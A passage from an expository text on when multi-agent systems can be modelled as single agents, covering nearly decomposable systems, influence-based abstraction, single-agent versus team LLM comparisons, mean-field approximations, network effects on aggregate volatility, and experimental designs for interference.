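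dA₁/dt = (A₂ − A₁) + 0.01(B₁ − A₁)

and the other cells follow the same pattern. Differences within a room fade at a rate of about 2, because each of the two cells moves towards the other at a rate of 1. The difference between the two rooms' averages fades at a rate of only 0.02.

Suppose the cells in room A start at 30 and 20 degrees and those in room B at 10 and 0. The table shows the temperature of the warmest cell, A₁, and what two simpler models predict for it. One treats room A as sealed, and the other tracks only the average temperature of each room.

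| Time | Actual temperature | Room A sealed | Room averages only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 25.0 |
| 1 | 25.5 | 25.7 | 24.8 |
| 10 | 23.2 | 25.0 | 23.2 |
| 50 | 18.7 | 25.0 | 18.7 |
| 200 | 15.2 | 25.0 | 15.2 |

The sealed model is off by only 0.2 degrees at time 1, when temperatures within the room have mostly evened out. By time 50 it is off by more than 6 degrees. The model based on averages is inaccurate at the start but nearly exact from about time 3, so one thermometer per room is then enough.

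The analyst also has to isolate the right unit. A model of cell A₁ alone would predict that it stays at 30 degrees and be wrong by 4.5 degrees at time 1, because its strong link is to the other cell in the same room.

Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were very common in practice, though he conceded that they are a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems. For example, employees deal mostly with people in their own department, and the price of a commodity depends mainly on a few other prices and on aggregates such as the general price level. Household consumption is an exception because it has strong links to most industries. In physical systems, strong interactions usually connect things that are close together, but Simon pointed out that nerve cells and telephone wires can strongly link distant things. An analyst should therefore draw boundaries based on who interacts with whom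 rather than who is nearby.

Weak links can still matter if there are many of them. If room A had a link of 0.01 to each of 100 cold rooms, it would lose heat at a rate of 1, and the sealed model would fail almost immediately. May's criterion also depends on both the number of links and their strength. Weak links are easier to ignore in the heat example because a small difference in temperature causes only a small flow. In Granovetter's crowd, by contrast, a slight change in one person's threshold decided whether 99 others rioted.

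### Reducing the outside world to a prediction

Even when an agent is strongly linked to another part of a system, it may need to know very little about that part. Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling (2019), in *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments*, give the example of a waiter who needs to know how long the cook will take to prepare a dish, but not how the cook prepares it. Their method, influence-based abstraction, uses this idea to build a one-agent model.

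In *Loss Bounds for Approximate Influence-Based Abstraction*, Congeduti, Mey and Oliehoek (2020) explain the procedure with a rover trying to reach a site on another planet. A satellite sometimes sends the rover a route plan, which makes the rover's next step more likely to succeed. The satellite's decisions depend on its battery and perhaps on other work, such as helping other rovers.

The modeller first chooses the local variables, which must include everything that directly affects the rover's observations and reward. In this example, they are the rover's position and whether it has a plan.

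Next, the modeller finds the outside variables that directly affect the local ones. The only one is the satellite's decision to send a plan. The battery affects the local variables only through that decision, so the model can leave it out.

The modeller then works out which parts of the local history help to predict the outside variable. For the rover, the useful part is the record of when plans arrived. Suppose the satellite sends a plan whenever it can and then needs two steps to recharge. A rover that has just received a plan can tell that none will arrive at the next step, even without any information about the satellite's battery.

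Finally, the prediction takes the satellite's place in the model. If y stands for the outside variable and I(y | history) for its predicted probability, then

P(next local state | local state, action, history) = Σ P(next local state | local state, action, y) · I(y | history)

where the sum runs over all values of y. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process in which the state includes the relevant history. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that its optimal policy is an exact best response in the full problem, provided that the other agents' policies stay fixed.

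Including the history makes the result exact. An agent that knew only how often the tit-for-tat partner cooperates on average would miss that its own defection causes the partner's.

Congeduti and colleagues define a fixed policy as any rule that maps what an agent has seen and done to its next action, which covers even an agent that learns by Q-learning. So an agent could in principle compute a best response to a partner that is still learning, if it knew how the partner learns. This is difficult because the number of possible histories grows quickly. With one yes-or-no fact per step, there are more than a million after 20 steps, and the agent needs a correct prediction for each.

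Exact predictions are therefore usually out of reach, and modellers train a neural network to make approximate ones. Congeduti and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward this can cost:

loss ≤ 2h² · R · e

Here h is the number of steps in the task, R is the largest reward (or penalty) in a single step, and e is the prediction error for the worst history. The error for one history is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities. For example, a task might have 10 steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each. If the prediction of a yes-or-no variable is never off by more than one percentage point, e is at most 0.02 and the agent loses at most 2 × 100 × 1 × 0.02 = 4, out of a possible total of 10. If the prediction can be off by 2.5 points, the limit is 10, which is the most the agent could lose anyway.

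The limit is loose because it allows for the worst possible mistake at every step. In practice, the network's average error was a useful guide. Congeduti and colleagues ran tests on the rover, a set of traffic lights and two firefighters, and found that the policies generally improved as the predictions did. The rover's policy was close to optimal after about six passes through the training data. All three problems were small, however, and the network learned from simulations of the whole system, which still required a model of the other agents.

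A best response also leaves out what happens to everyone else. In the traffic test, the agent controls the lights at one of four junctions and tries to minimise the number of cars waiting there. It only has to predict whether cars will arrive from the north and the east. Some of the cars it lets through may come back, and the local history can help it anticipate them. But its model doesn't count the cars waiting at the other three junctions, so the agent would send traffic on even if the next junction were jammed. The local model gets the agent's own outcome right, including the part of the response effect that comes back to it, but omits the spillover.

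The same is true if every agent uses such a model. Congeduti and colleagues show that if each agent's policy is optimal in its own local model and the predictions are good, the agents are close to an equilibrium. An equilibrium can still be worse for every agent than another outcome, as in the prisoner's dilemma, where both players would do better if they both cooperated.

### How far influence travels

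In a large network, an analyst may hope to include only an agent's near neighbours. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) proved that this is possible under certain assumptions. An agent's next state must depend only on its own action and on the current states of itself and its neighbours in the interaction graph. Each agent must choose its action based only on its own state, and rewards must have an upper limit and be discounted by a factor γ. The paper's examples are wireless devices, epidemics and traffic lights.

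Under these assumptions, a change moves along at most one link per step. If an agent is more than k links away, nothing about its present state or action can affect this agent's rewards for the next k steps. By the time the effect arrives, discounting has multiplied the rewards by γᵏ⁺¹. If r is the largest reward per step, agents more than k links away can therefore change this agent's total discounted reward by at most

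γᵏ⁺¹ · r/(1 − γ)

The second factor is the largest total the agent could get, so γᵏ⁺¹ is the share of it that depends on distant agents. With γ = 0.5, agents more than five links away account for less than 2%. With γ = 0.9, they could account for up to 53%, and those more than 20 links away could account for 11%.

How much this helps depends on the shape of the network. A junction along a single road has only 40 others within 20 links. In a network where everyone has ten contacts, three links can reach more than 900 people. The result is therefore much better suited to streets than to social networks, where a few links may reach nearly everyone.

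Influence fades faster with distance if the effect of agents' starting states dies out quickly. If that effect halves with every step and γ = 0.9, the limit drops below 1% of the largest possible total beyond four links, instead of beyond 43.

Without such forgetting, the guarantee comes entirely from discounting. It ensures that distant agents' effects arrive late, but those effects may still be large. In the earlier example of a ring of 1,000 people, the practice eventually reaches everyone, but people on the far side adopt it so late that the change barely affects a discounted total. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) drops the discounting, so the decay is no longer automatic. It still holds under a further condition on how the agents interact, and it also appeared in many randomly generated examples. If the links change at random,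 influence may fade slightly more slowly than exponentially, according to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Networked Systems* (2020).

Qu and colleagues use the decay to train agents that take account of others only within k links. With k = 0, this is the independent learning described earlier, and a larger k brings in more of the network. The agents' goal is to raise the average reward of the whole network, so each one considers its effects on everybody within k links. Their method therefore includes nearby spillovers, which a best response ignores. (It finds policies that small adjustments can't improve much, and these aren't necessarily the best ones.)

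The theorem doesn't apply if some information reaches every agent at once. A public price board or a shared forum puts every agent one link away from every other, even if few of them deal with each other directly.

### When one AI agent can stand in for a team

When all the agents in a group have the same goal and can pool their information, an analyst can treat the group as one agent. In the climbing game, for example, a single agent that chose both moves could try all nine combinations and keep the best.

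Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make a general argument for this. Let C be all the information available for a task and M the messages that members of a team pass to one another. An agent that has C could write the messages M itself and then do whatever the team would have done with them. The best single agent with C must therefore do at least as well as the best team that works from M. (This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem which says that processing data can't add information about the thing the data describe.)

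The argument holds only if the messages contain nothing that wasn't in C, so it doesn't cover a team whose members each look things up. The single agent must also make perfect use of C, but language models often overlook things in a long text.

Tran and Kiela tested the idea on questions that require combining several facts, using models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families. Teams often look better only because they use more tokens, so single agents and teams were given the same number to reason with. With 500 tokens, single agents answered 39.0% of questions correctly on average, and the best kind of team, a pair of debaters, answered 38.0%. With larger budgets, single agents were also the best or statistically tied for best. Debaters did better with 100 tokens (37.0% to 29.0%), but that was too few for either to reason usefully.

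A single agent can sometimes reproduce a team exactly. Many teams are one model playing several roles, such as writer and reviewer. Xu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* that one agent playing these roles in turn produces the same conversations with the same probabilities. This holds if tools always give the same result for the same input, the choice of who acts next depends only on what is visible in the conversation, and the team and the single agent use the same source of randomness (or none). The model then receives the same prompt at every step in both versions.

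They also compared the two versions on standard tests, mostly with GPT-4o mini, a small older model. For workflows designed by their own method, the single agent scored within 1 point of the team on all six main tests. For workflows designed by an earlier method, the single agent scored 68.4 on one set of questions, compared with the team's 72.1. The single agent was usually cheaper because it didn't reread the conversation each time the role changed, although for GPT-4o mini Xu and colleagues calculated this saving rather than measuring it.

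The proof doesn't extend to teams that mix different models, since one model can't reproduce another's answers. In a small trial, a team of GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku did about as well as the better of the two alone. But Xu and colleagues did not design that team by hand, and they expect well-designed mixtures to do better.

### When the task is too long for one agent

A single agent on a long job has to keep more and more text in view, which tends to make it less accurate. Splitting the job among agents gives each a fresh start, but information may get lost whenever one agent summarises its work for the next. Anchan and Sen (2026) model this trade-off in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. A team does better once the errors it avoids by starting afresh outweigh the errors it adds at the handoffs.

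In the paper's example, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time, and its chance of making a mistake rises from about 1% at the first transaction to 5% at the 22nd and 19% at the 100th. With these illustrative numbers, a single agent has a 57% chance of getting through 20 transactions without a mistake, while a chain of four agents handling five transactions each has a 71% chance. For 50 transactions, the chances are about 5% and 41%.

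Anchan and Sen then measured both kinds of error for a real model on such a task. The measurements implied that a chain of agents would start to do better at about 10 transactions. They tested ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and the chain did better each time, with a success rate within 9 percentage points of the prediction. They did not test shorter ledgers, so the crossover point is still a prediction.

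The advantage here comes more from memory than from having several agents. A single agent that replaced its old notes with a summary every five transactions would get much the same benefit and run the same risk of losing information.

The largest comparison of single agents and teams is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested 260 combinations of task, model and team structure, and gave single agents and teams the same tools and total budget. The table shows the single-agent success rate on each kind of task, and how much higher or lower the best and worst team structures scored relative to that rate.

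| Task | Single agent | Best team structure | Worst team structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The average difference across all tasks and structures was −0.3%, but almost no individual case was close to that average. Records of the agents' actions explain the two extremes. In the game Minecraft, a single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news while a second went through company filings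 and a third looked at operations, and a coordinator combined their findings.

The financial result is compatible with Tran and Kiela's, because the team's agents gathered new information separately, while a single agent ran out of budget before it had looked widely enough. When agents share a goal, an analyst can leave out conflicts of interest, but a test of one agent may still be a poor guide to how well the team performs. In this case, the single agent achieved 35% and the team achieved 63%.

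Kim and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and task in software and command-line work. However, the statistical effect behind the 45% figure is no longer significant after correction for the number of effects they tested. Office tasks are also a partial exception, since one team structure did slightly better than single agents that already succeeded 63% of the time. The rule also doesn't account for whether the work can be divided, which seems to matter more. Financial analysis and command-line tasks were about equally hard for a single agent, but only one of them benefited much from a team.

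### Finding bugs and building a game

Searching for security flaws in software is easy to divide, because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil anyone else's search. Anthropic compared two ways of organizing this search with Mythos Preview. In one, each agent separately searched an assigned section of code. In the other, 45 agents shared a forum, chose for themselves where to look in 15 open-source projects, and reviewed one another's findings.

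The separate agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or about 3 per million, and the coordinated group found 266 using 27 million, or about 10 per million. But the separate agents were confined to the core code, and roughly half of the group's flaws were outside it. Excluding those, the group found about 5 per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the separate agents' rate.

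Much of the group's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to search where flaws were easier to find, rather than from communication. A fairer test would give separate agents the same freedom. The group's members did build tools and specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic expects this sort of coordination to work better eventually. For now, multiplying the number of flaws one agent finds in the core code by the number of agents would give a reasonable estimate, with some allowance for duplicates. The two methods had 12 flaws in common, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they complement each other, but this also means that the group found more than half of the flaws that the separate agents found.

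Building a game is much harder to divide, since each piece of code has to work with the others. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours making a fantasy browser game. It measured how many of the agents' proposed changes ended up in the shared version and how much the agents worked on the same files.

Agents running the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited the same files but often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. The share of changes accepted into the game fell steeply as groups grew. Eighty copies of Opus 4.6 proposed 980 changes, few of which were settled. With Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, most changes were accepted, but only because each agent kept almost entirely to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got most of their changes accepted. It made little difference whether Anthropic assigned roles, put one agent in charge as chief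 executive or let the agents organise themselves.

The agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview kept to their own files, so they had few links between them, something like Simon's rooms. This prevented conflicts, and an analyst could have predicted fairly well from one agent's work whether its changes would be accepted. That work would have been a poor guide to the quality of the game, because a player encounters all the files at once. Every group's game was bad, including those by Sonnet 5, so working separately can't have been the only problem. The games ran too fast for people to follow and had interfaces nobody could understand, and such faults are hard to spot by looking at a single file.

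## Large populations: replacing everyone else by an average

Simon's rooms could be studied separately because their links were weak and few. An agent with weak links to thousands of others is harder to isolate, since together the links may matter a lot. But their combined effect can be easier to predict than the effect of any single link, because individual differences partly cancel out. A mean-field model uses this to replace all the other agents with their average behaviour, so that one agent again faces an environment that doesn't react to it.

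### Taking the price as given

Suppose N farms grow wheat. The price is 12 − m, where m is the average output per farm, and growing a units costs a farm a². Its profit is

a(12 − m) − a²

A farm that treats m as fixed, which economists call price-taking, does best with a = (12 − m)/2. If every farm does this, the average settles at m = 4, the price is 8 and each farm earns 16.

Price-taking isn't quite right, because a farm's own output is part of the average. In equilibrium, N farms that allowed for their own effect on the price would each grow 12/(3 + 1/N) units, which is 3.43 with two farms, 3.87 with ten and 3.999 with a thousand. The approximation is therefore poor for two farms but excellent for a thousand.

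The other farms' combined loss stays about the same however many farms there are. When one of a thousand farms grows an extra unit, the price falls by 0.001. The others sell roughly 4,000 units, so together they lose about 4. With a million farms, the price falls by a millionth, but the others sell about 4 million units, so they still lose about 4. This happens because one agent's effect on the average shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the number of agents affected grows in proportion to N.

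In the wheat market, this loss does no overall harm, because buyers save what the other farms lose. Suppose instead that the price is fixed at 12 and that waste from all the farms pollutes a shared river, lowering the value of every unit grown by m. The profit formula is the same, so each farm still grows 4 units and earns 16. Each extra unit still costs the other farms about 4, but now nobody gains in return. The economist Peter Hammond (1998), in *On f-Core Equivalence with General Widespread Externalities*, uses the term "widespread externalities" for effects like this, over which each individual has negligible control. The total pollution can still be large even though each farm's contribution is negligible.

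### Games and control

Mean-field theory has two versions, which treat this spillover differently. In a mean-field game, each agent optimises against a population whose behaviour it takes as given (Carmona and Laurière, 2026, *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning*). The solution is an equilibrium if the agents' best responses reproduce that behaviour. In mean-field control, a planner chooses one rule for everybody and accounts for how the rule changes the average.

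For the farms, the game gives m = 4. A planner who cares only about the farms would maximise m(12 − m) − m², which gives m = 3. The table shows the results per farm, where the buyers' gain is the difference between what the wheat is worth to them and what they pay:

| | Average output | Farm's profit | Buyers' gain in the wheat market | Total in the wheat market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-field game | 4 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
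| Mean-field control | 3 | 18 | 4.5 | 22.5 |

For the polluting farms, the planner's solution is better, at 18 instead of 16. In the wheat market, the same solution is a cartel, which hurts the buyers more than it helps the farms. Mean-field control accounts for spillovers within the population it models, but not for effects on people outside it, such as the buyers.

To solve a mean-field game, an analyst guesses the average and works out one agent's best response to it. The next guess is the average that would result if everyone responded that way. The analyst repeats this until the guess and the response agree. For the farms, a first guess of m = 0 gives a best response of 6, which becomes the second guess. The next guesses are 3, 4.5, 3.75 and 4.125, which approach 4.

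This can fail for the same reason that retraining a forecast can. If growing wheat cost only a²/4, the best response would be 24 − 2m. The equilibrium would be 8, but a guess of 7 would lead to 10, then 4, then 16. Moving only part of the way to each response often helps. Averaging each response with the previous guess gives 7, 8.5, 7.75 and 8.125.

In most applications, agents also have states that change over time, so one number isn't enough. For a fleet of taxis, the analyst might guess the share of taxis in each district at each hour. Given that guess, a single taxi faces an ordinary Markov decision process. The solution specifies where the taxi should go, and applying it to the whole fleet gives new shares to use as the next guess. In the control version, the distribution of taxis becomes the state of a single large decision problem, and the planner's actions move the whole distribution.

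Replacing everyone else by an average can greatly reduce computation. Thirty agents with two actions each have more than a billion joint actions, and each extra agent doubles that number. Averages also reduce the work of simulating a population. Carmona and Laurière point out that, for N agents, evaluating every pair takes a number of operations proportional to N², whereas updating everyone from a few averages takes a number proportional to N.

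Yardim, Goldman and He (2024) proved in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* that, without further assumptions, finding the equilibrium can be as hard as finding one in an ordinary game with several players, a problem for which computer scientists don't expect a fast general method. A large population removes the need to track individuals, but the average still depends on the agents' best responses, which in turn depend on the average.

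### How large the error is

Unlike in the wheat market, chance usually plays a part, so the actual average differs from the expected one. If each of N agents is busy with probability 1/2, independently of the others, the share of busy agents has a standard deviation of 0.5/√N. That is 5 percentage points with 100 agents and 0.5 points with 10,000.

The error of a mean-field model is usually of order 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. With 100 agents, the error is about 10% of the effect of one agent's randomness, and with 10,000 it is about 1%. Halving the error takes four times as many agents. These figures leave out a constant that depends on the problem, so 10,000 agents don't guarantee an error of 1%.

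The error can shrink faster. For a model in which states change linearly and costs are quadratic, Carmona and Laurière prove that the error in expected cost is at most proportional to 1/N. Random deviations of the average are as often up as down, so their first-order effects cancel. The remaining error depends on the squared deviation, which is of order 1/N.

They also trained policies for a simple version of this model on simulated groups of different sizes. Measured by cost in an infinite population, the policies learned from groups of two were about 0.22% worse than the optimum, and those learned from groups of 100 were about 0.06% worse. The result for groups of two is less remarkable than it looks, because the best policy in this example is the same for every group size. The experiment shows that small simulations can be adequate for training, but it doesn't show that two agents behave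 like a large population.

The error can also be much larger. Yardim and colleagues measured it by how much one agent could gain by abandoning the mean-field policy while everyone else followed it. For a task with H steps, they proved that this gain is at most proportional to

H²(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹)/√N

L is the largest factor by which a difference between two populations can grow in one step. If L is below 1, chance differences fade and the sum stays small. If L is 2, the sum reaches 1,023 after ten steps, and √N cancels it only with about a million agents.

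This is an upper limit, but Yardim and colleagues also constructed a case in which the error does grow this way. Agents repeatedly go to one of two places, Left or Right, and a small majority in one place attracts more than its share of agents in the next round. The mean-field model predicts an even split forever. In a finite population, chance always creates some imbalance, which grows about fivefold every two steps. With 10,000 agents, an initial imbalance of around 1% grows to affect the whole population in about six steps. With a million agents, this takes about nine steps, so a hundred times as many agents delays the failure by only three steps.

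Every rule in this example is smooth, meaning that a small change in the population causes a limited change in what happens next. But the limit is loose enough to let small deviations grow over time. Mean-field models are therefore safest when the population corrects its own deviations, or when the task ends before they have had time to grow.

A sudden threshold causes a simpler error. Suppose a power line trips when more than half of the heaters on it are running, and each runs independently with probability 0.49. A model that uses only the average predicts that the line never trips. With 100 heaters, the line trips about 38% of the time, and with 10,000 about 2% of the time. A larger population makes the error smaller, but how large it must be depends on how close the average is to the threshold.

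### When agents differ or share a source of chance

Standard mean-field models also assume that agents are interchangeable, so that only the number of agents taking each action matters, not which ones take it. Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri (2022), in *Can Mean Field Control (MFC) Approximate Cooperative Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning (MARL)*, point out that road junctions aren't interchangeable, because congestion at each one depends mostly on its neighbours. They let each agent respond to its own weighted average of the others. They prove that an ordinary mean-field model can still approximate the average reward of a group of N agents with an error of order 1/√N, under two main conditions. Rewards must depend linearly on the weighted averages, and every agent must have the same total influence, so that the weights others give it add up to 1.

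It is easy to see why these conditions help. If xⱼ describes what agent j does, then adding up the averages that all the agents see gives

Σᵢ Σⱼ W(i, j) · xⱼ = Σⱼ xⱼ · Σᵢ W(i, j) = Σⱼ xⱼ

The total is the same as if every agent had seen the population average. Some agents see more activity than average and others see less, but the differences cancel.

For example, suppose that a random half of the agents in a large ring are active, and that each agent is affected equally by its two neighbours. If an agent loses 1 when both neighbours are active and ½ when one is, the average loss is ½, as the population average implies. If an agent instead loses 1 when both are active and nothing otherwise, a quarter of the agents lose 1, but a model in which everyone sees an activity level of one half predicts no loss. Nonlinear effects on how agents' states change can make the totals wrong in the same way.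 Even when the total is right, the model provides little information about any particular agent, whose neighbours may be far from average.

More elaborate models keep some of the network. In *Non-exchangeable mean field games with moderate interactions and common noise* (Djete, 2026), each agent has a label between 0 and 1, and a function called a graphon gives the strength of influence between any two labels. Agents can also respond to how crowded their own surroundings are, as long as those surroundings still contain many agents. For example, if 10,000 agents are spread evenly along a line, a stretch covering 1% of it contains about 100 of them, which is enough for a meaningful average. Djete proved that the equilibria of large finite games approach those of this model, and that every equilibrium of the model is close to an approximate equilibrium of the finite games. The model is more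 complicated because it has a whole range of representative agents instead of one.

A common mean-field method first splits the value of a joint action into contributions from pairs of agents. This split can lead to worse plans when a reward depends on several agents jointly. *Many-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (He, Doshi and Banerjee, 2021) gives an example with four workers, each linked to two of the others in a diamond. A worker can act in its own interest, act for the group, or balance the two, and part of the reward depends on what all four do. Splitting the value into pairs leads to plans with a total reward of 12. The best plan, in which one worker acts for itself, one balances and two act for the group, earns 13.

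The mistake is splitting the reward into pairs. Ignoring the workers' identities would have been harmless on its own, because the group's reward depends only on how many workers choose each action. He and colleagues therefore recommend keeping those counts. With 100 agents and three actions, there are 5,151 possible sets of counts, compared with about 5 × 10⁴⁷ joint actions. In their experiments, learning from counts matched the mean-field method on some networks and beat it on others, where the mean-field method settled on worse policies.

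Averaging also requires that chance affects agents separately. When agents share a model or a signal, their errors are correlated and need not cancel, however many agents there are. An analyst can sometimes deal with this by including the shared factor in the model. *Mean-Field Control based Approximation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mondal, Aggarwal and Ukkusuri, 2023) proves that the error is still of order 1/√N if all agents observe a common state, such as the weather, and change independently given that state. The model then predicts one average for rain and another for sunshine, but adding agents doesn't reduce the uncertainty about which will occur.

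In their mid-2026 book, Carmona and Laurière describe learning methods for mixed populations as rare. Existing methods typically use two groups of similar agents, or one major agent and many minor ones. The main areas they list for further research include networks of local interactions, agents that see only part of the situation, and learning from a fixed set of past data. Another is establishing how close a policy learned from a mean-field model comes to the best policy for the actual, finite group.

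### Hubs and giants

The remaining assumption is that no agent dominates the average. Economists long used it to argue that trouble in a single firm or industry could not cause a recession. If n industries have independent good and bad years, the ups and downs should mostly cancel, leaving fluctuations in total output proportional to 1/√n. *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Acemoglu, Carvalho and colleagues, 2012) showed that this cancellation depends on which industries supply which others.

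In their model, each sector of the economy uses labour and the products of other sectors. A sector's influence, vᵢ, is the percentage change in total output when a shock raises that sector's productivity by 1%. It includes the effect on the sector's customers, on their customers, and so on down the chain. The influences add up to 1. If the shocks are independent and each has standard deviation s, then the standard deviation of total output is

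s · √(v₁² + v₂² + … + vₙ²)

The square root is the Euclidean length of the vector of influences, so aggregate volatility is individual volatility multiplied by that length.

If all sectors have equal influence, each vᵢ is 1/n and the length is √(n · 1/n²) = 1/√n, as the traditional argument says. At the other extreme is a star, in which one sector supplies all the others. Let α be labour's share of production costs. Every sector then has an influence of α/n, and the central sector has an additional 1 − α. However large n becomes, the length never falls below 1 − α. The table shows the volatility of total output when each sector's volatility is 10% and α is one half:

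| Number of sectors | Equal influence | Star |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 5.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

Averaging fails when some sectors supply far more of the economy than others. The number of links doesn't determine this, since sectors have equal influence whether none of them trade with each other, each buys equally from all the others, or they form a ring in which each supplies the next. A ring of banks was fragile because a bank fails once its buffer runs out, whereas sectors in this model pass shocks on in proportion.

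Counting a sector's direct customers isn't enough either. Acemoglu and colleagues compare two economies with the same number of large suppliers and the same number of customers for each. In the economy where the large suppliers all depend on a single common supplier, volatility doesn't vanish however finely we divide the economy into sectors, while in the other it can keep falling. Ford's chief executive made a similar point in 2008, when he asked the US Senate to rescue his company's rivals, General Motors and Chrysler. The three companies shared so many suppliers and dealers that the collapse of either rival could have stopped Ford's production within days.

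Trade between US industries looks more like a star than a set of equals. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that volatility falls more slowly than 1/n^0.15 as the number of industries, n, grows. They base this on how many customers industries reach directly and through one other industry. If we ignore constants, the 474 industries in their 1997 data would reduce volatility by a factor of at most about 2.5, compared with 22 under the traditional argument. The estimate assumes that the observed pattern would persist if the economy were divided into more industries.

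Very large firms have a similar effect even without supply links. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, showed that shocks to individual firms don't average out when a few firms are much larger than the rest. A firm that produces 20% of total output and has a volatility of 10% contributes 2 percentage points of volatility, however many small firms produce the other 80%. Gabaix found that shocks to the 100 largest US firms appear to explain about a third of the variation in US output growth.

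An analyst who finds a hub or a giant can still average over the other agents. Models with one major agent and many minor ones do this, representing the major agent explicitly. The minor agents can then respond to what the major agent does, and the major agent, unlike a price-taking farm, has to allow for its own effect on the average.

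## How to test whether interaction matters

Acemoglu and colleagues could see the links between US industries in national statistics on who buys from whom. Most analysts have no such record, so they have to infer from behaviour whether agents affect one another. They could run a randomised experiment, but the usual analysis assumes that agents don't affect one another.

### The assumption of no interference

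In a standard experiment, a researcher gives a treatment, such as a drug or a new version of a website, to a random half of the units and compares the two halves. The purpose is to estimate how outcomes would differ if every unit got the treatment rather than none. This works only if there is no interference, meaning that each unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment.

There are more than a million (2²⁰) ways to assign a treatment among 20 units, and each unit could have a different outcome under each of them. If there is no interference, meaning that no unit's treatment affects another unit's outcome, each unit has only two possible outcomes, one if it is treated and one if it isn't. Randomisation makes the treated and untreated groups alike at the start, but it doesn't stop units from affecting each other afterwards.

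Suppose 20 sellers share an online marketplace where customers always buy 100 items a week, and each seller normally sells 5. The marketplace gives ten sellers better photographs. Those ten then sell 60 items a week and the other ten sell 40. Comparing the two groups suggests that better photographs raise sales by 50%, but if all 20 sellers had them, total sales would still be 100. Each seller with better photographs gained one sale and each seller without them lost one, so the difference between the groups includes both changes. Running the experiment on more sellers would make the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

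Interference can also hide part of a benefit. Suppose an improved news feed raises a user's activity on a social network by 2. Active users also give their friends more to read, which raises a user's activity by a further 4 times the share of friends who have the new feed. If a random half of users get it, their activity rises by 2 + 2 = 4 and everyone else's rises by 2. The experiment shows a benefit of 2, although giving the feed to everyone would raise activity by 6.

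### Designs that reveal spillovers

One solution is to use several separate markets and treat a different share of the sellers in each. The table shows weekly sales per seller if a customer is one and a half times as likely to choose a seller with better photographs as one without:

| Share of sellers treated | Treated seller | Untreated seller | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 5.0 | 5 |
| 25% | 6.7 | 4.4 | 5 |
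| 50% | 6.0 | 4.0 | 5 |
| 75% | 5.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 100% | 5.0 | – | 5 |

To detect the spillover, we have to compare markets, because treated sellers sell 50% more than untreated ones in every mixed market. Across markets, untreated sellers' sales fall from 5 to 3.6 as more of their rivals get better photographs.

A simpler design is cluster randomisation, in which the researcher treats whole groups or leaves them alone. This removes the bias completely if agents affect only members of their own group, but few groups are so self-contained. In the social network example, suppose 30% of friendships fall within groups and the researcher treats half of the groups. Then 65% of a treated user's friends have the new feed (the 30% in the same group and half of the rest), compared with 35% of an untreated user's friends. The measured benefit is 2 + 4 × 0.3 = 3.2, which is still much less than 6.

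Cluster randomisation also makes estimates less precise, because members of a group tend to resemble each other. A group of 100 people whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.1 provides about as much information as nine people with uncorrelated outcomes. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) warns that this loss of precision can outweigh the reduction in bias. For example, an individual experiment with a bias of 1 and a standard error of 0.5 is typically off by about 1.1. A clustered experiment with a bias of 0.3 and a standard error of 1.5 is typically off by about 1.5.

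The framework in *Network experimentation at scale* runs both kinds of randomisation side by side by default. Without interference, both estimate the same effect, so a gap too large to be due to chance is evidence of interference. Finding no such gap doesn't rule out interference, because the groups may not capture the links that matter.

### Job counselling in France

In 2007 and 2008, the French government paid private agencies to give intensive counselling to graduates under 30 who had been looking for work for at least six months. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) tested whether graduates who received counselling were taking jobs from others. The researchers sorted 235 local labour markets into 47 sets of five similar areas. Within each set, they randomly assigned each area a different share of eligible job seekers to be offered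 counselling: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. They then randomly chose which job seekers in each area would get an offer. About a third of those with an offer enrolled.

The table shows differences in the share of people with a stable job eight months later, among those who had been out of work at the start:

| Comparison | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Offer compared with no offer, in areas with the programme | +2.5 |
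| No offer in areas with the programme, compared with areas without it | −2.1 |
| Offer compared with areas without the programme | +0.4 |

An ordinary trial would have produced only the first row. In an area with 1,000 eligible job seekers and 500 offers, that result would have suggested that the programme created 12.5 extra stable jobs. Taken at face value, the other two rows imply that the 500 people with an offer held 2 more stable jobs in total than they would have without the programme, and the 500 without an offer held 10.5 fewer.

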